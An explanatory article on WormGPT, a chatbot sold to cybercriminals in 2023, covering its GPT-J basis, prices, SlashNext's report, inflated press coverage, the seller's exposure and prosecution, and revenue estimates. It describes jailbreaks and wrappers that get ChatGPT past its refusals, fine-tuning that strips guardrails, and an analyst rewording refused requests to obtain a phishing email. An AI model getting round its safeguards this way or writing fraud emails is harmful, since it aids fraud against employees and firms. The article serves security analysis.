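# WormGPT: the 2023 criminal chatbot, SlashNext's report and the dispute over what it could do

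## What WormGPT was, who sold it and how it ended

WormGPT was a paid chatbot for cybercriminals, on sale from June to August 2023. It ran on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text and computer code. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, also runs on an LLM, but OpenAI gave it guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. WormGPT's seller, who went by the name "Last", promised a chatbot without guardrails and offered it on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking forum. The security firm SlashNext made the product famous with a post on 13 July 2023. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs named the man behind the seller's account, and sales stopped within about a day. Portuguese prosecutors later brought charges. How much the tool could do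 is still in dispute, and the answer depends partly on which model it used.

### Why fluent text matters to a fraudster

Phishing means impersonating a trusted sender, such as a bank or an employer, in messages meant to obtain money, passwords or access. Much of it is sent in bulk, but business email compromise (BEC) is narrower. A criminal posing as a manager or supplier emails an employee and asks them to pay an invoice or disclose something confidential. These emails often have no infected attachment or link to a false website, so security software has little to examine, and the fraud depends on whether the employee believes the text.

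Clumsy English has long been one way to spot these emails, as DomainTools' *The Early Bird Gets the WormGPT*, the notes to a security podcast, points out. A payment request in broken English, supposedly from a finance director who is a native speaker, may prompt the employee to call and check. A language model removes that clue. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), a reprint of the SlashNext post, describes a forum user who advised others to polish translated emails with ChatGPT. The Trend Micro researchers Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, go further and argue that neither coding nor foreign languages are barriers to a criminal career any more. That seems too strong for BEC. Even with a chatbot that writes good English, the fraudster still has to know who pays whom in the company and which supplier is waiting for money, and needs a sender's address that the employee will trust.

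### Three ways to offer a chatbot that does not refuse

A model trained only on raw text has no guardrails, because refusals come from later training and from filters around the model. A seller can therefore choose an open model, one whose files anyone may download and run, that never had guardrails. No outside company can then switch the service off or read what customers type. The drawback is lower quality, since such a model continues text and often does not do what the user asks.

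Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, can fix some of those problems. Training on example requests with good answers teaches the model to follow instructions. Training on malicious code would make it more likely to produce such code. Fine-tuning can also remove the guardrails from an open model. People call a model without guardrails "uncensored", whether it lost them or never had them.

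The cheapest product to build is a wrapper, which passes users' requests to someone else's model under a new name. If that model has guardrails, the seller adds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Customers get the capabilities of a much larger model, but only until its developer disables the jailbreak. They could also have looked for a jailbreak themselves. Evil-GPT, which a seller advertised for $10 on 9 August 2023 as an alternative to WormGPT, was probably a wrapper. Sancho and Ciancaglini found a forum user who claimed to have tried it and said it needed a key to OpenAI's service.

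Last insisted that WormGPT was not a wrapper, telling forum users that jailbreaks of ChatGPT were unreliable and that this was a fully customised system. When a prospective buyer asked in July 2023 what model it used, Last said it was GPT-J, an open model from 2021, trained on data from several sources with a focus on malware. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a security firm's retrospective, recounts the exchange and adds that the creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model on malware code, write-ups of software exploits and phishing templates. SlashNext repeated the claim about training data, but qualified it with "allegedly" and noted that the author kept the datasets confidential. Sancho and Ciancaglini judged WormGPT most likely the only real custom LLM on Hack Forums, but conceded that they did not know what data had gone into any fine-tuning. None of these accounts is based on an inspection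 of the model itself, so the evidence that it used GPT-J is the seller's own repeated and consistent statements.

### GPT-J

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, released GPT-J in 2021. Training took about five weeks on Google's cloud computers, according to InfoQ (2021). The model's documentation, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, lists 6,053,381,344 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. EleutherAI trained the model on the Pile, a text collection of about 825 gigabytes that the group had assembled. The model's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 English words for the request and reply together.

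According to its documentation, GPT-J's developers had not fine-tuned it for use as a chatbot and did not intend anyone to deploy it without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. It had not been trained to refuse requests, and the documentation warns of harmful or offensive output and recommends that a person filter it. Because the training data was in English, the model was unsuitable for translation or for writing in other languages. A fraudster with poor English could have used it against English-speaking victims, but it would have been little use against firms that work in French or Japanese.

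The gap between GPT-J and the ChatGPT of mid-2023 can only be estimated, because GPT-J's documentation compares it with GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-J performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 of nearly the same size, and clearly worse than the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, GPT-J scored 66.1%, the smaller GPT-3 67.4% and the full GPT-3 78.9%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, they scored 69.7%, 70.3% and 76.2%. ChatGPT in mid-2023 ran on GPT-3.5, a successor to the full GPT-3, and for paying subscribers on the stronger GPT-4.

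ChatGPT's other advantage was that OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, but narrowing this gap took little computing. In March 2023 the software company Databricks fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter EleutherAI model, on about 50,000 questions and answers and called the result Dolly. *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 30 minutes on one machine, and it prints answers from before and after. Asked for a short advertisement for a used camera, the raw GPT-J rambled about whether the offer was a scam, while Dolly wrote the advertisement. Asked for five science fiction books, GPT-J wrote a confession about procrastinating, while Dolly listed five titles but included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. The programmer Willison (2023), in *24th March 2023*, called the raw model "extremely difficult to interact with" and the tuned one much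 more like ChatGPT.

The company chose these examples itself, and Conover and colleagues stress that the model was notable for following instructions, not for the quality of its text. Still, the experiment makes Last's story plausible. If WormGPT ran on GPT-J and did what users asked, somebody had almost certainly fine-tuned it, and by the spring of 2023 a small team could afford to do so. Such fine-tuning would not have given it the knowledge or reasoning of a model many times larger.

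### The sale, the features and the prices

The seller, Last, announced on Hack Forums in March 2023 that WormGPT was in development. Sancho and Ciancaglini list its aims as fast and stable replies, unlimited characters, no censorship and a strong focus on privacy. The seller later said on another forum that work had begun in February. Sales on Hack Forums began on 28 June, according to *Dark AI tools*, a study of the market by the security firm Outpost24. On 14 July, the day after SlashNext's post, a user called "Laste" posted a second listing, on Exploit. The security firm Sophos describes Exploit as a prominent Russian-language forum where criminals trade access to computer systems, malware and stolen data. Outpost24 treats Last and Laste as the same seller.

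Two sources give other starting dates. The Portuguese police put the launch in early 2023, which fits the date WormGPT was announced better than the date it went on sale. *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, a comparison of the two criminal chatbots by the security firm LevelBlue, says WormGPT was "born in March 2021". That cannot be right, because WormGPT was built on GPT-J, which came out a few months later. The date is perhaps a slip for March 2023.

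The seller advertised a chatbot that remembered the conversation, gave access to "multiple AI models" and had no character limit. Sancho and Ciancaglini describe code formatting as a planned feature, whereas SlashNext listed it in July as one the tool already had. A second version, WormGPT v2, was supposed to improve privacy and formatting and let users switch between models. Some of these claims are hard to reconcile with WormGPT being based on GPT-J. Customers could perhaps type as much as they liked, but unless the developers had altered the model, it could process only about the last 1,500 words. And if users could switch models, the product must have included others besides GPT-J. LevelBlue looked at the seller's screenshots of v2 and noted that it had no proof they were genuine.

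The sources largely agree on the prices:

| Offer | Price | Differences between sources |
|---|---|---|
| One month | €60 to €100 | Sancho and Ciancaglini give only €100; LevelBlue and SOCRadar give the range |
| One year | €550 | LevelBlue gives this price for v2 as well |
| Private installation | €5,000 | Outpost24 gives the figure once in dollars and once in euros |

The listing on Exploit priced v2 at €550 a year (about $618 at the time), according to Kaseya's *Threat Insight*. Krebs on Security (2023), Brian Krebs's cybercrime news site, reported licence prices of €500 to €5,000, a range that doesn't cover the monthly subscription. Outpost24 also found separate dollar prices, starting at $90 a month, from a person who was probably the product's developer.

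### Krebs's article and the closure

Krebs identified the seller, Last, from information that was publicly available. Soon after joining Hack Forums in early 2021, Last had told several users that his name was Rafael and that he came from Portugal. Anyone who searches a member's posts on the forum can see the account's earlier names. Krebs found the account's original nickname this way, and a web search for it led him to Rafael Morais of Porto. Morais, a 23-year-old programmer, did not deny being Last when Krebs contacted him. He put his own share of the work at about a third and said that other programmers had helped to build the tool. He also said that the service had used GPT-J since its launch.

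By then the sales pitch had changed. The first advertisement had offered "everything blackhat related that you can think of", meaning anything to do with criminal hacking, and disclaimed responsibility for what buyers did. At the end of July the WormGPT sales channel declared, "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" It blamed the press for the bad name and said the word "blackhat" in its own title was a joke. The original thread on Hack Forums disappeared, and new advertisements described WormGPT as a privacy-focused alternative to GPT without limits.

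Morais told Krebs that WormGPT now blocked anything to do with murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and financial crime. He said that a block on BEC was in preparation, and that such emails were still possible but mostly came out incomplete. It is unknown whether the blocks worked. There is some reason to doubt it, because in late July Last was still assuring a forum user that WormGPT would write malware that most antivirus programs could not detect, according to Krebs on Security.

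Krebs published his article on 8 August 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini and SOCRadar all date the end of sales to the same day. Outpost24 says Last announced the end on 9 August, and found that the seller also removed the videos and other demonstrations. A late-evening post read in different time zones would explain the difference. Customers who had paid for a year got about six weeks of service.

Last said he shut WormGPT down because of excessive media attention. Outpost24 notes that the announcement came right after the article that named him, but doesn't conclude that the article was the cause. Three years later, the Portuguese press reported that the creator gave up when other hackers began asking him for help with more serious crimes, such as cloning credit cards. He may have had all of these reasons, but only the article explains why he stopped that week.

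### Arrest, charge and sentence

The case reached a court. The FBI passed it to Portugal's criminal police, the Polícia Judiciária, who arrested a young man in early 2025, according to Neto's *Jovem português criou um gémeo "mau" do ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper Público. RTP Madeira, a regional service of the public broadcaster, reported that the police called the operation "Neural Kill Switch" and said they had seized the system's entire basic computing infrastructure.

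On 12 November 2025 prosecutors charged him with three counts of computer sabotage. Their notice, Ministério Público's *Sabotagem informática*, says that between mid-2022 and August 2023 he made, advertised and distributed the programs Artic Stealer, Wormer Maximum and WormGPT. The prosecutors asked the court to confiscate €24,290 as the proceeds. The notice describes the programs as suitable for attacks on computer systems but doesn't mention any specific attack by a customer using WormGPT.

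It also gives no name, and Neto uses an invented one, so neither source confirms that the defendant is the man Krebs identified. The one indirect link is the name of a data-stealing program. Krebs had found Last advertising "Arctic Stealer" in August 2022, and the prosecutors' list contains the same name with one letter missing.

*Cria um “ChatGPT do mal” e podia ter ganho milhões* (Laranjeira, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a court spared a young Portuguese man from serving time in prison for creating a "ChatGPT do mal", an evil ChatGPT. The product's nickname and the circumstances closely fit the WormGPT case. The court took into account his confession, his clean record, his help to the police and the fact that he had stopped before he knew anyone was investigating him.

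## SlashNext's report of July 2023 and the press coverage that followed

SlashNext, which sold protection against fraudulent email, published its post on 13 July 2023, about two weeks after WormGPT went on sale. The author, Daniel Kelley, was a reformed criminal hacker who researched cybercriminals' methods with the firm. He described one experiment with WormGPT, which was the source of most of what journalists wrote that month about the tool's abilities. More than 100 news websites covered the story, according to *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024), written for the email security firm Abnormal.

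### Kelley's post

Kelley began with three screenshots from cybercrime forums, which Security Boulevard describes in its reprint. The first showed the tip about polishing translated scam emails with ChatGPT. Kelley concluded that attackers who were not fluent in a language were "now more capable than ever" of writing persuasive emails in it. The tip did not require a criminal chatbot, or even a jailbreak, because a request to make a business email more formal looks innocent and ChatGPT's guardrails would probably not have blocked it.

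The second screenshot showed forum users offering jailbreaks for ChatGPT, which Kelley said were becoming more common. He used the third to introduce a new development, writing that malicious actors were building and advertising "their own custom modules similar to ChatGPT", though WormGPT was the only one he named.

SlashNext had got access to WormGPT through what Kelley called a prominent forum often associated with cybercrime. Kelley listed the tool's features and passed on what the seller had said about its training data. He wrote that the team had run tests "to comprehensively assess the potential dangers", but he reported only one, in which the team told WormGPT to write an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fraudulent invoice. According to *ChatGPT with no ethical boundaries*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, the post included a screenshot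 of the result, in which the sender posed as the company's chief executive.

Kelley called the results "unsettling" and the email "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning". He described WormGPT as similar to ChatGPT but with "no ethical boundaries or limitations", and said it was a significant threat even when novices used it.

Kelley also claimed that generative AI in general can give fraudulent emails good grammar, which makes them look legitimate, so people or filters are less likely to flag them. He added that attackers with limited skills can attempt sophisticated BEC because the software does the writing. He advised companies to train their staff, to set up alerts for outside emails that impersonate managers or suppliers, and to flag messages containing words like "urgent" or "wire transfer". The alerts and the keyword filter don't rely on spotting bad English, so they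 should work about as well against a chatbot's email as against a badly written one.

### What the experiment could establish

The screenshot is good evidence that WormGPT existed, answered requests and did not refuse this one. Baron and Wojtyla describe how forum users came to suspect that several later "evil" chatbots were only wrappers around ChatGPT, and how some of these products refused criminal requests.

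The evidence that the email was persuasive is much weaker. Kelley gave only his own opinion, knowing that the email was fraudulent and written by a machine. He didn't report sending it to anyone, so there is no success rate. He didn't say how many emails the team generated before choosing this one. He also didn't give the same task to ChatGPT or a human writer, so this one email can't establish whether WormGPT offered fraudsters anything new or was "similar to ChatGPT".

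An analyst at LevelBlue soon attempted part of the missing comparison. The analyst had no access to WormGPT, so they took the samples that SlashNext and the seller had published and tried to get equivalents from ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused a direct request for the phishing email. When the analyst reworded the request, it produced an email that was more polite than WormGPT's and too long, and shortening it took several rounds of changes. The analyst thought the final text looked official and that a criminal could use it. After the analyst presented the task as legitimate, ChatGPT also wrote a Python program to the same specification as one of the seller's malware examples. It still refused openly malicious requests.

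LevelBlue concluded that on these samples there was "not much difference" between the two tools if the user worded the requests to ChatGPT properly. This comparison shares some weaknesses with Kelley's experiment, since one person judged the results and no one tested the emails on recipients. The samples also came from people with a reason to pick impressive ones, which if anything favoured WormGPT. On this evidence, WormGPT's advantage was that customers didn't have to reword their requests. That could matter to a novice, but it is much less than the press coverage suggested.

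### SlashNext's interest in the story

Kelley's post ends by offering a personalised demonstration of SlashNext's product and a trial that takes five minutes to set up. The firm's chief executive, Patrick Harr, made the sales argument more directly in Security Boulevard's *SlashNext Report Shows How Cybercriminals Use Generative AI*. He said that WormGPT's grammar was so good that no amount of training was likely to help employees detect its emails, and that companies would need AI to fight AI. SlashNext sold software that did this with machine learning and LLMs. But Kelley's first recommendation was staff training. If Harr was right, that advice was close to useless, and neither of them offered data on how often trained employees are deceived.

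Other firms that wrote about WormGPT had similar interests. Baron and Wojtyla end by inviting readers to book a demonstration of Abnormal's competing product. Such an interest is a reason to give little weight to a seller's adjectives when no measurements accompany them, though it does not make a report false.

Kelley was also more careful than many of the journalists who relied on him. He hedged on the training data and wrote that WormGPT "presents itself" as a criminal alternative to GPT models, attributing that claim to the seller as well. The trend he described was real. Sancho and Ciancaglini found a spam tool whose seller advertised ChatGPT-written text in April 2023, three months before Kelley's post, and a popular Hack Forums thread where members shared and discussed jailbreaks. *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, a Sophos study of criminal forums, also documents the trade in jailbreaks.

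Several security specialists have agreed with his general claims. Mike Parkin, an engineer at the security company Vulcan Cyber, told SiliconANGLE for *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) that chatbots help criminals who are not native English speakers. He added that a phishing email is almost the opposite of malicious code, because its author wants to be clear rather than obscure. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, later made the same point about language. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point says that such tools lower "the bar to enter cybercrime". These informed opinions do little to show how good WormGPT was, because they concern a whole class of tools, most of which are better than GPT-J.

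Kelley later said in The Daily Beast's *Inside the Underground World of Black Market AI Chatbots* that many of WormGPT's rivals were wrappers around a jailbroken ChatGPT. He said WormGPT was the only malicious product he had come across that he "felt actually used a legitimate custom LLM". Kelley had used the tool, so his impression is some evidence, but he did not say what he based it on.

### "ChatGPT's evil twin"

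Kelley's post does not use "ChatGPT's evil twin", the nickname that made WormGPT famous. PC Gamer, in *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals*, credited it to Adrianus Warmenhoven, a cybersecurity expert at the VPN company NordVPN. Warmenhoven may not have been the first to use it. On 18 July 2023 the Pakistani newspaper The News used "ChatGPT's evil AI twin" in a headline without crediting anyone. The joke is obvious enough that more than one person may have thought of it.

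Warmenhoven described WormGPT as the result of a "game of cat and mouse", in which OpenAI kept tightening ChatGPT's restrictions and criminals kept looking for ways around them. He took its arrival as a sign that criminals wanted "to drive this technology forward". This is an odd description, because the seller said WormGPT ran on a free model from 2021. PC Gamer itself wrote that WormGPT had "aced" SlashNext's test, although the test had no standard for passing and included no other chatbot.

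The phrase spread to very different kinds of coverage, including pieces by sceptical writers. Laptop Mag used it in an article that warned of "a cybersecurity hellscape of epic proportions" and compared internet security to a doomsday clock seconds from midnight. The article's evidence of AI-written malware was a statement about ChatGPT by the head of WithSecure, another security firm. By 21 July the phrase had reached *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2023), a podcast from the Identity Theft Resource Center, which helps victims of identity crime.

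The comparison with ChatGPT was also misleading, because a reader who knew ChatGPT would have expected the same abilities without the refusals, and a fine-tuned GPT-J would have been much less capable. The seller had encouraged the comparison by calling WormGPT "the biggest enemy of the well-known ChatGPT", and Kelley's summary supported it.

### How the claims grew

Some of the errors came from careless reading of Kelley's report. He wrote that WormGPT was based on GPT-J, "which was developed in 2021". On the same day, SiliconANGLE reported that WormGPT itself had been "initially developed in 2021", which made it look established when it had been on sale for two weeks. Kelley also wrote that personalised emails from tools like ChatGPT could increase an attack's chances of success. SiliconANGLE reported that hackers were already using WormGPT and "significantly increasing the success rate"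 of their attacks, although nobody had measured a success rate.

The Independent's *ChatGPT rival with ‘no ethical boundaries’ sold on dark web* has the same kind of mistake. The newspaper reported that SlashNext had called WormGPT a "sophisticated AI model", but Kelley used those words for ChatGPT. It also reported that researchers had warned of attacks "on a never-before-seen scale", a phrase that is not in his post. According to the subheading, Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that the "AI tool" was "extremely useful" to criminals, but Europol was writing about ChatGPT, as the article later makes clear.

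Other outlets then copied The Independent. The News rewrote the article on 18 July and kept the phrase "sophisticated AI model" and the claim of unprecedented scale. *What is Worm GPT?* (Mahirova, 2023), published the same day in the culture magazine Dazed, repeated both. Its headline went further and called WormGPT "the new AI behind the recent wave of cyberattacks", but Mahirova named no attack in which anyone had used it.

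Several other writers turned a possible danger into a current one:

- The Decoder attributed to Kelley the news that a "new wave" of convincing fake emails was hitting employees, though it added that he was referring to what he had seen on forums. It also changed the target of the test email from an account manager to a customer service representative.
- eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat AI Tools Fuel Rise in Business Email Compromise (BEC) Attacks* blamed ChatGPT and similar tools for a "dramatic rise" in BEC. Kelley's post has no figures on the number of attacks.
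- Infosecurity Europe's *The Dark Side of Generative AI*, from the organisers of a security trade fair, cited SlashNext for the statement that criminals had "extensively used" WormGPT for BEC. The only use Kelley reported was his own team's.
- One headline, which Baron and Wojtyla quote, had WormGPT "Secretly Entering Emails, Raiding Banks". A program that writes text on request does neither.

The most repeated number came from SOCRadar, which reported on 20 July that WormGPT's channel on the messaging app Telegram had gained more than 5,000 subscribers. People can follow a Telegram channel without buying what its owner sells, but SOCRadar captioned a screenshot "WormGPT reaches 5K users" and described the followers as potential criminals using the tool in real attacks. GBHackers, a cybersecurity news site, then reported that the "AI tool" had gained over 5,000 subscribers in a week and treated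 this as proof that criminals were rapidly adopting it. DataBreaches.net reposted the headline on 21 July.

SOCRadar's dates suggest that the channel started on 16 July, three days after SlashNext's post, when the story was already in the news, so many of its followers may have been journalists, security researchers and curious readers. Krebs on Security reported in August that, according to the seller, roughly 200 customers had paid.

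Warminsky covered the same evidence carefully in *By criminals, for criminals*, for the security news site The Record, attributing the claims about WormGPT to SlashNext and writing only that the email was the kind of text that could form part of a BEC scam. But Warminsky also wrote that commercial AI tools typically block people from polishing such emails, although Kelley's first screenshot had shown a criminal recommending ChatGPT for that job.

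### Early sceptics

Some people doubted the story from the start. The ConsumerAffairs article *WormGPT is an AI platform built specifically for scammers* introduced WormGPT as ChatGPT's "evil twin", but it also quoted Dominic Chorafakis of the cybersecurity firm Akouto, who said WormGPT changed the security landscape no more than ChatGPT already had. He argued that a moderately experienced programmer could get help with malware from ChatGPT by wording requests well, and that criminal groups had for years been selling malware services far more capable than either chatbot. He accepted that WormGPT would answer openly malicious requests that ChatGPT refused, but thought it "likely less dangerous than more advanced models that are legitimately available".

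Chorafakis did not say he had tried WormGPT. He argued from the quality of the underlying models, and GPT-J's test scores support his argument. It is more convincing for malware than for BEC, because a short, polite request for payment is much easier for a model to write than a working program. For a fraudster who only wanted such an email, a mediocre model that never refused might have been good enough.

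The journalist Kyle Wiggers, whom ReversingLabs quotes, also pointed to the model's age, calling GPT-J "practically ancient history" and nowhere near as capable as GPT-4. He saw "no reason to panic". Tom's Hardware, in *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend*, said that few if any privately developed chatbots would match ChatGPT's general abilities, because training a model without proper funding and data was still slow and expensive. The site also suggested that WormGPT might be a trap, built to give criminals malware that would always be caught and would identify its sender, but it neither offered nor claimed to have evidence for this. It still repeated SlashNext's verdict on the email without questioning it.

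The Hustle, a business newsletter, predicted that the price would limit the number of customers, and pointed out that BEC had cost victims $2.4 billion worldwide in 2021, before any of these chatbots existed. It also quoted a buyer on the forum where WormGPT was for sale, who said the tool was "not worth any dime".

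## What forum posts, payments and the seller's own statements show

By early August 2023 the seller was making much the same argument as the sceptics. Morais told Krebs on Security that anyone who tested WormGPT could see it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" or from a jailbroken ChatGPT. In a farewell post quoted by Outpost24, Last called the tool "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Last wrote that a well-known jailbreak would get equal or better results from ChatGPT itself, and that anyone could use GPT-J to similar effect.

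Last made much bigger claims while the product was on sale. In late July, he said he was "99% sure" that malware written in the programming language Rust would get past most antivirus programs. Even in the interview with Krebs, Morais said that the size of the dataset was "the game changer" and that the model had become five or six times better since its release. He gave no test results and declined to discuss where the models behind WormGPT came from.

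Morais had a motive for each version of his story. Big claims helped to sell licences, but by the time of the interview a journalist had connected his name with a product advertised for crime, and a tool that did nothing new was easier to defend. Sophos found that one of the developers announced new restrictions in early August and the closure a day later, so that developer was already trying to make the product look harmless when announcing the closure.

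The modest version is still more believable, because GPT-J's test scores and LevelBlue's comparison both support it. But even the farewell post's phrase "an unrestricted ChatGPT" overstates what a GPT-J model could do. The post also implied that the seller's own training data had added little, which conflicts with the claim that the dataset was the game changer. The data probably helped more than the post implied but less than that claim suggests, given how much fine-tuning had helped in the Dolly experiment.

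The antivirus claim is harder to judge. Last made it to a forum user as a prediction and offered no test to support it. A newly written program may well get past software that looks for known files, but it could still fail to work.

### Whether a working service existed

SlashNext had used WormGPT, and Outpost24 describes a second sign that it worked. On 21 July a careless customer publicly shared the address of its programming interface, through which other software sends requests to the model. The interface required no password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. Outpost24's researchers also found the machine hosting the customers' login panel by reconstructing part of its internet address from screenshots that Last had posted with the address blacked out. The panel was still running after the project closed.

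A scammer could easily build a login panel, but an interface that holds a conversation is hard to explain if there was no product. A working chat doesn't show which model was behind it, because a wrapper around another chatbot would also have replied.

The view that WormGPT had a custom model comes mainly from Sancho and Ciancaglini, who based it partly on a comparison with other criminal chatbots. They pointed out that even a dedicated team needs months to develop one customised model. WormGPT's seller had announced the project three months before releasing it, whereas a single Telegram channel advertised four supposed criminal models, including FraudGPT, within days of each other. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that any of the four worked. Schwartz (2023), in *Inside the Rise of ‘Dark’ AI Tools*, followed their judgement that WormGPT appeared to be real, but added that reviewers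 suggested it "underdelivered".

One small piece of technical evidence comes from *Malla*, a 2024 study of criminal LLM services by Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University. The study compared code from these services with code that GPT-3.5 produced under public jailbreaks. It measured Jaccard similarity, the share of elements that two samples have in common, on a scale from 0 to 1. The code in WormGPT's advertisements had an average similarity of 0.16 to the jailbroken GPT-3.5 code and 0.17 to code from other criminal services. Every other service's code was closer to GPT-3.5's. One would expect this if WormGPT was not a ChatGPT wrapper, but the difference is tiny and the seller chose the samples.

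Lin and colleagues also built a classifier to identify which of six models, including GPT-J, had written a reply. It was right in roughly 87% of cases. They could have used it to test the seller's account directly, but they had no replies from WormGPT because their attempt to buy access failed. They paid in cryptocurrency through a website that promised to email access automatically once it confirmed the payment, but they received nothing. The same thing happened when they tried to buy FraudGPT and a product called BLACKHATGPT.

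Lin and colleagues report that several forum users told similar stories about WormGPT. Sophos found users on Hack Forums and XSS, a prominent Russian-language forum, who alleged that WormGPT was a scam. Another Hack Forums user complained that their licence had stopped working. Others were sorry to see WormGPT close, which suggests that at least some people had received something.

### Impostors and a rival seller

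These reports could all be true if the buyers were not all paying the same person, and Outpost24's chronology shows how that could have happened. On 15 July, Last told a forum user that the project's developer was thinking of buying all of it. The next day, a new Telegram channel appeared, run by "darkstux", who Outpost24 thinks was probably that developer. A website promoting WormGPT also appeared. On 21 July, Last opened a separate channel and denied having any website or other group. Last wrote that the only official sales threads were those on Hack Forums and Exploit, and that "the rest are resellers or scammers!"

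Outpost24 thinks there is a realistic possibility that Last did sell the project to darkstux. Both channels closed on the same day in August, which suggests the two were connected. If so, darkstux may have been offering the real tool, despite what Last said about resellers. Outpost24 also reports that swindlers set up websites and Telegram channels to sell access to criminal chatbots that didn't exist.

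The 5,000 Telegram subscribers that press coverage attributed to WormGPT were probably followers of darkstux's channel, because SOCRadar reported the number on 20 July, a day before Last's channel opened.

Several details suggest that Lin and colleagues paid an impostor. The shop was called "WormGPT v4", although LevelBlue had found the seller advertising only a v2. Lin and colleagues list a monthly price of €109, which matches neither Last's prices nor darkstux's $90. Last had also said there was no website. The shop used the same payment host as FraudGPT's, but this is weaker evidence because unrelated sellers can use the same hosting company.

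They don't give the date of the purchase. If they paid after 9 August, the genuine seller might have had nothing to deliver either. Another WormGPT site on their list has a name very similar to "Updgame", which Outpost24 records as one of Last's aliases. An impostor could have copied the alias, or Last's denial could have been untrue.

The complaints on the forums may have had more than one cause. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the services' own sales pages, only in other discussions, and one of the two threads they cite was about WormGPT's closure. Outpost24 saw posts suggesting that some customers had bought yearly or lifetime licences. Someone who had paid for a year could reasonably call the August closure a scam even if the chatbot had worked.

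WormGPT was therefore more likely a working service sold alongside fake ones than a fraud from the start. A licence that stops working presumably worked before, and SlashNext's test and the exposed interface are both inconsistent with a product that existed only in advertisements. This doesn't settle individual complaints, because the published accounts don't establish which seller took each buyer's money.

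### How much the forums discussed AI

To find out what criminals in general thought of such tools, Sophos researchers read discussions of LLMs on Exploit, XSS, Hack Forums and Breach Forums, an English-language forum that specialises in stolen data. On two of the four, they found fewer than 100 posts about AI, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

Many of the posts about AI offered stolen ChatGPT accounts or shared jailbreaks. On the forums with more skilled members, people mostly discussed what AI might do for them in future. Members of Hack Forums and Breach Forums were more likely to post AI-generated code, but Sophos saw no new or sophisticated malware among it. Some users did get help with ordinary programming, such as converting code from one language to another.

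Sophos called its work exploratory and warned that the posts were not representative of all criminals, since it had not done interviews or surveys. It also acknowledged that there might be livelier discussions in less visible places. This is a serious limitation here because WormGPT's sellers used Telegram, which Sophos did not study. The comparison with cryptocurrency also sets a high bar, since cryptocurrency was an established technology that criminals already used.

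Sancho and Ciancaglini found somewhat more interest on Hack Forums, which had opened a section called "Dark AI". Most users there discussed jailbreaks and alternatives to ChatGPT, and hardly anyone discussed building models. They attributed this to criminals having no real need for their own LLM, because ChatGPT already worked well enough.

The number of sellers grew faster than these discussions suggest. Lin and colleagues searched nine criminal forums and marketplaces with 145 LLM-related keywords and collected 13,353 listings, only 25 of which offered a criminal LLM service. But such listings rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023, when WormGPT became famous and closed. Outpost24 noted that sellers advertised newcomers such as Evil-GPT and WolfGPT as the next WormGPT. They had evidently concluded from the publicity that they could make money.

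### The money

Lin and colleagues put WormGPT's revenue at $28,325 over about two months, but this figure is almost certainly too high. They identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address as WormGPT's and looked up the payments in public records. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments totalling 0.2414 bitcoin, and the Ethereum address received 57 totalling 2.4116 ether. The researchers valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542.

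Those values don't fit the amounts. The bitcoin value implies a price of about $110,900 per bitcoin, but StatMuse's *bitcoin price monthly 2023* gives a high of $31,815 for July to September. Even at that price, 0.2414 bitcoin would have been worth less than $7,700. The ether value is too low. It implies a price of about $640 per ether, but Official Data's *Ethereum Price in 2023* gives $1,925 at the start of July and $1,628 at the start of September.

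A better estimate uses prices from the beginning and end of the period. On 20 July, the day of the first payment, bitcoin was just under $30,000 and ether just under $1,900 (Nahar, 2023). On 14 September, two days after the last payment, bitcoin was about $26,500 and ether about $1,600 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023).

| | Bitcoin | Ether | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value according to Lin and colleagues | $26,783 | $1,542 | $28,325 |
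| Value at prices of 20 July 2023 | about $7,200 | about $4,600 | about $11,800 |
| Value at prices of 14 September 2023 | about $6,400 | about $3,900 | about $10,300 |

The real total was therefore about $10,000 to $12,000. Lin and colleagues probably added the price of one bitcoin to the price of one ether, instead of multiplying each price by the number of coins. They finished collecting listings on 12 October 2023. The next day, according to the cryptocurrency news site Forkast, one bitcoin cost $26,745 and one ether $1,543. These prices are within $40 of their bitcoin figure and $1 of their ether figure. They repeated the $28,000 total in their conference slides in August 2024, and the organiser's official page for the study carries no correction.

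Morais's claim of roughly 200 paying customers is difficult to check against these records. Two hundred one-month subscriptions at €60 to €100 would have brought in €12,000 to €20,000, more than the two addresses received. But the recorded payments begin three weeks after sales did, and Last may have used other addresses. The claim also fits the €24,290 that Portuguese prosecutors wanted to confiscate as the proceeds of three programs, but only if most customers bought a single month, since 200 one-year subscriptions at €550 would have brought in €110,000.

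Some of the 84 payments may not have been purchases. Lin and colleagues say they checked that the amounts matched the prices of the services, and they list a price of €109 a month, or roughly $120. But the ether payments averaged only about $70 to $80, so at least some must have been too small to buy a month at that price. They could have covered a month at €60, the lowest reported price.

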